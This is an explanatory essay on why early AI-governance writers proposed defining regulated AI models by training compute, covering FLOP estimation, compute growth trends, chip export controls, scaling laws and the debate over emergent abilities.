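# Early arguments for defining regulated AI models by training compute rather than capability

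## What a training-compute threshold is and what it was meant to solve

A training-compute threshold is a legal line that sorts AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Models above the line are subject to extra requirements that usually don't apply to models below it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first such threshold, requiring companies to report to the US government on any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on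 governing AI systems after training, describes the use of such thresholds as broadly established across the advanced economies.

In 2022 and 2023, before the laws were passed, writers on AI governance argued that a law aimed at the most advanced models should identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They reasoned that nobody could know in advance what a model would be able to do, or measure it reliably afterwards. The proposal seems odd at first, because legislators worry about models that help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, and training compute measures neither ability.

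### Counting the operations

The models at issue are neural networks. A neural network has a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the parameters. For a language model, the training data is text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The computer predicts the next token, measures the error, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. Nearly all of this work is adding and multiplying numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

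Total training compute is easy to confuse with computing speed, because chip makers advertise how many operations a chip can perform per second. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which peaks at 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week at that speed. A small cluster that runs for a year can perform as many operations as a large one that runs for a month, and a compute threshold treats the two alike.

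There are two ways to work out the total. One starts from the model. OpenAI set out the reasoning in an appendix to its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). When the computer processes a token, it performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so this "forward pass" costs two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this "backward pass" costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

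$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which gives $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. OpenAI's own figure, from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters, is $3.14 \times 10^{23}$. The formula leaves out the attention operation, by which the model relates tokens to one another, and the appendix puts this at typically under 10 per cent of the total.

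For *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, $N$ has to be the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the formula to one such model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active for any token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the result is $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

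The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised speed that a real training run achieves. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains why this share is well below 100 per cent. Chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and few workloads keep every part of a chip busy. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to its database of models, gives a typical range of 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. It also estimates the compute for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. At 125 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, the total is $8.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

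The hardware formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how many chips a developer would need to cross a threshold. Suppose a chip peaks at $10^{15}$ operations per second and a run achieves 40 per cent of that, or $4 \times 10^{14}$. In 100 days one chip performs about $3.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, so a run of $10^{26}$ needs about 29,000 chips. GPT-3 would need 91 over the same period. With A100s at 30 per cent utilisation, the number for $10^{26}$ rises to roughly 124,000. Heim and Koessler assume a rental rate of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which they call optimistic. At that rate the 29,000 chips cost about $125 million to rent for the 100 days. Their own figure for $10^{26}$ is $70 million, which implies much more useful work per chip than this example assumes.

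Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has the details, since the second usually requires a guess about utilisation. But the methods need different information, which matters to a regulator. A developer can use the first before training starts, and someone with the data centre's records can use the second without seeing the model.

### Where known models fall

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
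|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer (Google, 2017) | $7 \times 10^{18}$ | Outside estimate by Epoch AI |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | Developer's own calculation |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ | Published calculation |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | $5.6 \times 10^{23}$ | Published calculation |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | Published calculation |
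| Llama, 8 billion parameters (Meta) | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | Outside estimate in *ÜberWeb* |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | about $2 \times 10^{25}$ | Outside estimate from second-hand reports |

When people in this debate call a model "large", they may mean its parameters or its training compute, and the thresholds concern compute. A model with more parameters does not always take more compute to train. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla 70 billion, yet their training compute is almost the same, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla on four times as much text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama took more than twice the compute of GPT-3 with less than a twentieth of its parameters. The Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a paper written largely by researchers at Google and DeepMind.

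Outsiders often have only a rough idea of how much compute was used to train a commercial model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* puts GPT-4 at roughly a fifth of $10^{26}$ operations, or $2 \times 10^{25}$. Epoch AI grades its own GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", a grade whose 90 per cent confidence band extends a factor of 31 in either direction. Around $2 \times 10^{25}$, that band runs from about $6 \times 10^{23}$, roughly Chinchilla's training compute, to $6 \times 10^{26}$, well above both the European and American thresholds. The band may be too wide for compute, because Epoch AI grades each model by the least certain of three recorded numbers (compute, parameters and dataset size). OpenAI does not have this difficulty with its own model, so a threshold that relies on developers' own reports avoids an uncertainty that affects one relying on public information.

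The other uncertainty is which computation to count. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training). They then improve it through post-training, which includes further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or on its own scored answers (reinforcement learning). A preamble to the AI Act counts all of it, including the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They say that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and that outside firms fine-tune the same model many times, so a rule that counted it would require repeated re-measurement. That was a reasonable view in 2024, but it depends on post-training staying small. Reinforcement learning also uses more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 to 10 operations per parameter for each token the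 model generates, against 6 for a token of pre-training, because the computer must first run the model to produce the text it then learns from. None of the thresholds that *Beyond Training* surveys covers inference, the computation used to run a finished model.

These disagreements might change a model's compute total by a modest factor. Thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so the disagreements don't affect how most models are classified, but they could determine whether a model close to a threshold falls above or below it.

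### The regulator's problem

A rule that applies to only some AI models must define which ones, and it can do so by four kinds of criteria. The first is what a model can do. For example, a law might cover any model able to guide a non-expert through making a nerve agent. The second is how the developer made the model, which includes the amount of training compute and the choice of algorithm or data. The third is how people use the model, as in the AI Act's special duties on systems for hiring or education. The fourth is who made the model. For example, a law might cover every company above a certain research budget.

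Jonas Schuett compared the first three in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), judging them by the qualities lawyers expect of a legal definition, such as precision. He found that all three did better than a definition of "artificial intelligence" itself, and he advised the European Commission to consider defining capabilities. The fourth basis has had less support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described generic thresholds based on the developer as undesirable given the state of the industry at the time.

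Any of these definitions can be *over-inclusive*, catching cases that the law has no reason to regulate, or *under-inclusive*, missing cases that the law exists to deal with. Raising a compute threshold excludes more of the harmless models, but it also misses more of the dangerous ones.

Capability seems the natural basis for regulation because it is much closer than compute to what legislators fear. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the best-known proposal of that year, started from capability. It proposed rules for "frontier AI" models, defined as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.) This definition is hard to apply because some of the proposed duties would begin while a developer was still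 building the model, before there was anything to test for dangerous capabilities.

In legal terms, a rule works *ex ante* if people can tell whether it applies before a developer trains the model, and *ex post* if they can tell only afterwards. A test of capability is ex post. By the time anybody can run it, the developer has spent the money and the finished model is stored on a server, where a thief could copy it. Anderljung and colleagues found no rigorous way to determine ex ante whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. The planned number of FLOP was a rough substitute, and they offered $10^{26}$ as an example of a possible threshold.

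Training compute is a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) observes that it is an indirect proxy for risk, since compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. Heim and Koessler divide the first step in two. More compute goes with a lower rate of prediction error, and a lower error rate goes with greater capability, which in turn goes with more risk. None of these links is perfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk, though they defend its use.

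How much the threshold's crudeness matters depends on what happens to a model that crosses it. If crossing it led straight to a ban, every misclassification would either ban a safe model or allow a dangerous one. Most advocates instead wanted the threshold as a *filter*, which selects models for closer examination without judging them dangerous. Regulators already use such filters elsewhere. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, though a platform that large may do no harm. Heim and Koessler want regulators to apply a compute threshold first, to find the models that deserve scrutiny, and then a capability threshold, meaning a level of tested ability, to decide which safeguards each model needs. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP if its capabilities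 or impact match those of models above that threshold.

On this understanding, compute did not have to be a good measure of danger. It had to be better than the alternatives at the first stage, when little else about a model was available. The advocates made five claims for it:

1. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training begins.
2. Compute is a quantity, a single number that anyone can compare across models.
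3. A very large training run is hard to hide.
4. More compute goes with more capability, a pattern that researchers have measured and call scaling laws.
5. Checking the number is cheap.

Anderljung and colleagues added a practical virtue, that compute is expensive, so a developer who crosses the line can probably afford to comply.

Critics objected mainly that algorithms become more efficient, so a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year, and that a model's size is a poor predictor of the harm it does.

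## 2018 to 2022: why compute was singled out among the inputs to AI

In 2023, advocates of compute thresholds took most of their claims about compute from work that was several years old. Hardly any of that work dealt with which AI models a law should cover. Some writers wanted to forecast AI progress, and others, such as Hwang (2018) in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted policymakers to pay attention to chips.

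Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, complained that reports on AI and society discussed computing power only in terms of its growth, ignoring who designed the chips, who made them and in which countries. He thought governments could influence AI through hardware because it was more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and harder to put beyond their control. He suggested export controls, trade policy, support for domestic chip making, and standards for the chips that run AI inside products. These measures apply to hardware and do not separate regulated AI models from unregulated ones.

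### How fast training compute was growing

In May 2018, two months after Hwang's paper, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published measurements of training compute in OpenAI's *AI and compute*. They wrote that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute for training. They found algorithms and data difficult to track, but compute "unusually quantifiable".

Amodei and Hernandez measured compute as the total used to train one model, because they thought this figure was most likely to track how powerful the best models were. They rejected the speed of one chip and the capacity of the largest data centre, since technical limits kept developers from spreading a single training run over all the chips they owned. The thresholds of 2023 and 2024 use the same measure.

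They estimated this total for 15 well-known systems, counting operations where they could and otherwise working from chip time. They compared the two methods on AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks. Counting operations gave about $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, and chip time gave about $5.0 \times 10^{17}$. They aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough when the totals differ by factors of thousands.

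The compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, doubling every 3.4 months. At the pace of Moore's law, which has the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. An addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. It recommended only that governments consider giving academic AI researchers more money, since some kinds of research were becoming expensive.

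Later datasets showed slower growth in compute. Lennart Heim, an engineer who went on to become one of the main advocates of governing AI through compute, updated the figures for a four-part series that includes his *Compute governance and conclusions* (2021). *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) then compiled data on 123 milestone systems going back to 1952.

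| Dataset | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, addendum | 1959 to 2012 | 10 | about 2 years | 1.4-fold |
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Heim | 2012 to mid-2021 | 57, including older ones | 6.2 months | 3.8-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
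| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |

Sevilla and colleagues think the OpenAI figure differs so much from the others because Amodei and Hernandez fitted one trend to what were really two. Around the end of 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began to train models with roughly a hundred times as much compute as other notable systems of the time. A single line from the ordinary models of 2012 to AlphaGo Zero crosses from one group to the other, so it rises faster than the trend within either. After 2017, the same approach makes growth look slow. Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and concluded that growth had stalled.

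Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser wrote in *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, that training compute had continued to double every 3.4 months, more or less unbroken, up to GPT-3. That is hard to reconcile with the models' total training compute. About 31 months separate AlphaGo Zero from GPT-3, long enough for compute to grow more than 500-fold at that rate. Measured from AlexNet to GPT-3, the doubling time is a little under five months.

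The slower figure for large models also has problems. Sevilla and colleagues separated large-scale models from ordinary ones partly by intuition, then justified the split with a statistical test. They had few large models and warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

The disagreement affects how long a legislature has to prepare before training runs reach a threshold. Suppose the legislature sets the threshold at ten times the compute of the largest training run to date. The largest run will reach that level in about 11 months if compute doubles every 3.4 months, or about 33 months if it doubles every 9.9 months.

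### Data, algorithms and compute as things to regulate

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) later made the fullest argument for choosing compute over the other inputs. People were already citing a draft in March 2023, and the lead author, Girish Sastry of OpenAI, had also worked on the addendum to the 2018 analysis. The paper argues that data, algorithms and trained models are intangible and easy to share, and that one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else. Chips are physical objects, and a chip running one developer's training run is unavailable to another developer.

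The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, shows why algorithms are hard to regulate. Amodei and Hernandez listed the original Transformer among important results that needed little compute. After Google published the design in 2017, no government could have withdrawn it. There is also no unit for measuring how much of an algorithm a model contains, and if a law names a particular algorithm, developers can change the algorithm.

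Data can at least be counted, in tokens or images. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, treat the growth of image datasets from millions of pictures to billions as a useful sign of progress. But a count does not reflect content, so ten billion words of advertising would be treated the same as ten billion words of chemistry. Datasets are also easy to copy, and developers can sometimes replace data with compute. Hwang gave the example of self-play, in which a system learns a game by playing against itself and so creates its own training examples. A rule that limited data collection would not affect such a system.

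Hwang doubted that the advantage of compute would last. Researchers were working on ways for models to learn from a few examples or carry knowledge from one task to another, and either might reduce the need for chips. He thought dependence on hardware would push researchers to solve these problems. This was an early form of the objection about algorithmic efficiency, five years before the debate over thresholds. But he also expected significant computing power to remain a key part of building effective systems, and so far he has been right.

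Sastry and colleagues confine their analysis to deep learning, on the ground that it dominates the field. They acknowledge that this biases them towards finding compute important, since deep learning uses unusually large amounts of it. They also accept that small, specialised models could pose major risks, for instance in military use, and that governing compute would probably miss them.

### The four properties

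Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute a practical thing to govern. Other writers had stated most of them years earlier.

One argument for singling out compute was that it is **detectable**. Hwang wrote in 2018 that governments could monitor hardware more easily than software. In 2021 Heim added that large computing centres need buildings the size of football fields, a great deal of electricity, and water for cooling. He credited this list to Anderljung and Carlier's *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (2021), a collection of suggestions from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then based in Oxford. Such a data centre can draw as much power as a small town, so an electricity company or a planning office would have some idea that it exists. Whether a developer could still hide a training run became a topic of its own in March 2023.

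Compute is **excludable**, meaning that the owner of a chip can refuse to let someone use it. The clearest example is cloud computing, where a developer rents chips in someone else's data centre. In the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim said that a cloud provider can cut off a worrying customer at any moment, whereas a government has much less control over a chip once it has left the country. Nobody can cut off access to an algorithm that is already on someone else's hard drive.

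Amodei and Hernandez claimed in 2018 that compute is quantifiable. Cloud billing illustrates this, since providers charge customers for a number of chips over a number of hours. Heim pointed out in the interview that providers know little else. They promise not to look at their customers' work, which is why Netflix can run on Amazon's computers while competing with Amazon's video service. A provider's records therefore show how much compute a customer bought, but not whether the customer used it for one large model, fifty small ones or something other than AI.

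The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. Only a few companies can design or fabricate the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre whose staff helped write the report, compares this with nuclear technology. Nuclear exporters control some civilian goods because they could also help build a bomb. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three. AI chips for data centres were also only about one in 400,000 of all the chips made in 2022, so governments could control them without affecting ordinary computers.

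Different properties of compute support different policies. A government that wants to keep chips from a hostile state needs a concentrated supply chain and the ability to exclude buyers. A compute threshold in a law on AI models needs neither, but developers must be able to count their operations and regulators must be able to catch those who lie about the count.

### The export controls of October 2022

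Heim guessed in 2021 that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly, and might even classify it as a weapon "within the next decades". The US Commerce Department imposed harsher restrictions the following year, on 7 October 2022, when it required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China.

The department had to say which chips it meant. It could have listed products by name, or described chips "intended for AI" and left exporters to argue about intentions. Instead it used two numbers. The rule covered a chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, if its processing performance also reached 4,800. That second figure is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and

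$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992$$

The chip's transfer rate is 600 gigabytes per second, so it fell just inside the rule on both counts. An exporter could work this out from the manufacturer's data sheet without knowing what the buyer planned to do. The rule targeted data-centre chips for training AI and used the numbers as a proxy for that purpose. Heim explained in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that many people mistakenly assumed it concerned chips for tanks and rockets, which are closer to the chip in a washing machine.

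The precedent also shows how companies respond to a published threshold. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but a transfer rate of only 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the department rewrote the rule and dropped the transfer-rate test. A developer planning a training run slightly above a compute threshold could likewise shrink the run to stay below it, and regulators would then face the same choice between accepting the workaround and changing the threshold.

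The parallel between chips and AI models is limited. A chip's speed is fixed in the factory and is the same for every copy, so a government can look it up once. Training compute builds up over months in one developer's data centre and is not listed on a data sheet. The export rule showed that a government was willing to use a technical quantity as the legal definition of something it feared, but it did not show whether such a quantity would be as easy to establish for a model as for a chip.

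### Monitoring compute and defining a model by it

Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, came closest to connecting compute with the regulation of particular developers. They wanted governments to build a permanent capacity to measure AI, which would include testing systems already in use, such as commercial face recognition, for racial bias and running competitions to track new capabilities in fields such as robotics. They listed compute as one of several inputs to track, along with data, research networks and funding. They observed that the amount of compute used to develop a language model is directly related to its potential for benefit and harm, so a government that monitored where companies use large amounts of compute might learn early who is likely to build highly capable systems.

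Whittlestone and Clark proposed an early-warning system, which would alert officials to large training runs that they may then decide to investigate. A legal threshold instead imposes duties on a developer once its model crosses it, whatever officials think of the model. Whittlestone and Clark also expected governments to work from published papers and commercially available products, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal information. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, depended on companies reporting figures that they might never publish.

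Regulators can also monitor chips instead of models. In the 2023 interview Heim said he wanted something like a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, and information on who was using them. Such a registry and a model threshold would cover different companies. Five thousand A100s at 30 per cent utilisation perform about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 100 days, which is below the European threshold, and about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ in a year, which is above it. A cloud company might own ten times that many chips and train no models of its own, and a developer that rented them could cross the threshold without owning any. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, also calls for mandatory reporting of hardware stockpiles, along with capabilities and incidents.

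None of these works from 2018 to 2022 proposed that a law on AI models apply from a stated number of FLOP. Hwang asked for chip policy, Amodei and Hernandez asked for research funding, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to be better informed. Heim reported in 2021 that people in AI governance broadly agreed on keeping compute from less cautious developers, though not on specific policies. A less prominent paper or a government submission may have named a figure before 2023, so no one can safely be credited with being first. Anderljung and colleagues offered an early example, $10^{26}$ FLOP, in July 2023, five years after evidence appeared that compute could be counted.

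A threshold also needed a reliable connection between training compute and what a model can do. Whittlestone and Clark drew this connection from the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. If it had turned out weaker than they thought, a monitoring office would have spent some of its time watching the wrong data centres, and a law with a threshold would have put duties on the wrong companies.

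## 2020 to 2023: the evidence that more compute gives more capability

The scaling laws that Whittlestone and Clark relied on came from an experiment at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded how well each one predicted text. They trained the models on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had shared.

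The researchers judged each model by its *loss*, a measure of prediction error. At each point in a test text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's overall loss is the average across the test. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent, since $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$.

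Across eight orders of magnitude of compute, the loss followed a simple formula:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute. This assumes that the developer has enough text and picks the best model size for that compute. $C_0$ is a constant, about $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, which depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. The loss falls slowly as compute grows because the exponent, 0.05, is small. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much ($2^{20}$). At GPT-3's $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the formula gives a loss of 1.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of 17 per cent on the right token. At a tenth of that compute, it gives 1.98 and 14 per cent.

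The returns to compute were small but steady, and later work has mostly agreed on their size. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares the published exponents and finds that nearly all are close to 0.05 when researchers fit this form of curve.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that changing the ratio of a model's depth to its width by a factor of 40, with the number of parameters fixed, barely changed the loss. This helps the case for a compute threshold, because a regulator would otherwise need to ask about many more details of a model's design. But the finding covers only variations on one design. As *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out, researchers usually measure scaling laws while holding the architecture and training data constant, but these differ between competing developers.

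### Chinchilla and the case against counting parameters

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train on more text, or do both. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it to make the model larger. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. For two years developers followed this advice, building ever larger models and training nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens.

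Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the earlier result partly to the learning rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for every model and measured losses partway through it, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length.

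Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is the lowest possible loss, since text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would make some errors. The middle term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the last term is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, these terms are 0.05 and 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. For Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, they are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94 on about the same compute.

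DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test the finding. The table compares it with three other models and calculates compute as $6ND$. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and guessing scores 25 per cent. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 43.9% | 76.2% |
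| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 60.0% | 74.5% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 67.6% | 77.4% |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ | not given | 76.6% |

(The simple formula overstates the gap in compute between Gopher and Chinchilla.) Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups, it averaged 65.1 per cent against Gopher's 54.4.

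A law that covered every model above 100 billion parameters would have included GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG but missed Chinchilla, the best of the four. Models with the same parameter count can also be trained with very different amounts of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained with about $3.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, twelve times what GPT-3 got. Compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of training text, so a developer can't lower it by trading one for the other.

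The same experiment shows that compute is an imperfect measure too. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU with nearly equal compute, and MT-NLG did worse than Chinchilla on LAMBADA with almost one and a half times the compute. The comparison with Gopher is not perfectly clean, since DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and the mix of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at large scale. Even so, most of the gain seems to have come from a better training method, which a FLOP count does not measure.

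### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gave strong evidence that scaling was predictable. OpenAI trained a series of small models, none using more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$ to their losses. Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is training compute, $b$ is negative, and $c$ is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI extended the curve, without using any partial results from the run, and very accurately predicted the model's final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data.

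A regulator learns little from a model's loss on computer code, so OpenAI also tried to forecast an ability. It predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, leaving out the 15 hardest problems and sorting the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training finished, basing them on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

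The method works only for problems that every smaller model can solve at least occasionally, given enough attempts, because researchers can't extend a trend from a pass rate of zero. Most of the abilities that worry legislators are ones that smaller models don't have at all.

OpenAI said that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". One of its examples was Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4's exam gains over its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were also uneven. It scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. In American school mathematics competitions, it doubled GPT-3.5's score on the AMC 12 but scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10.

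OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's training compute from the report. The graphs show each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can see that the curve is smooth but not how many FLOP each point represents.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is its average error over a huge number of tokens. Very few of those tokens test whether the model can add two numbers, and even fewer test whether it can plan the synthesis of a toxin. The loss can therefore fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly.

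*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, whose lead author was Jason Wei of Google, collected abilities that seemed to be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. It calls such abilities emergent, and they could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and then performance jumped. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at about $10^{23}$ FLOP, so the compute at which the same ability appeared differed between the two families by a factor of about five.

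Results on the Word in Context test, which measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, surprised developers more directly. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was at fault. Chinchilla also did no better than chance. PaLM, which had a broadly similar architecture and was trained with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, then scored well above chance, so scale had been enough.

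In April 2023 three researchers at Stanford proposed another explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must write a five-digit answer, gets each digit right with probability $p$, and receives credit only if the whole answer is correct. If the digits are independent, its score is

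$$\text{accuracy} = p^5$$

When $p$ is 0.5, the model scores 3 per cent. At 0.8 it scores 33 per cent, and at 0.95 it scores 77 per cent. The underlying skill has improved steadily, but a graph of the scores shows almost nothing followed by a steep climb. (Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the digits are not really independent, but the approximation produces curves like the published ones.)

In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether apparent sudden jumps in ability as models grow come from the way answers are scored. They gave four sizes of GPT-3 two arithmetic tasks. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with scale. With many more test questions, they also found that the small models scored above chance, at rates too low for the original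 tests to detect. On BIG-bench, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one giving credit only for an exact match and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. They also produced artificial jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergence, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had partly foreseen this. They noted in 2022 that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress, and they found that loss on six of their tasks improved in small models while the scores stayed flat. They did not think the scoring method explained everything, and knowing its effect did not let them predict the scale at which a score would jump.

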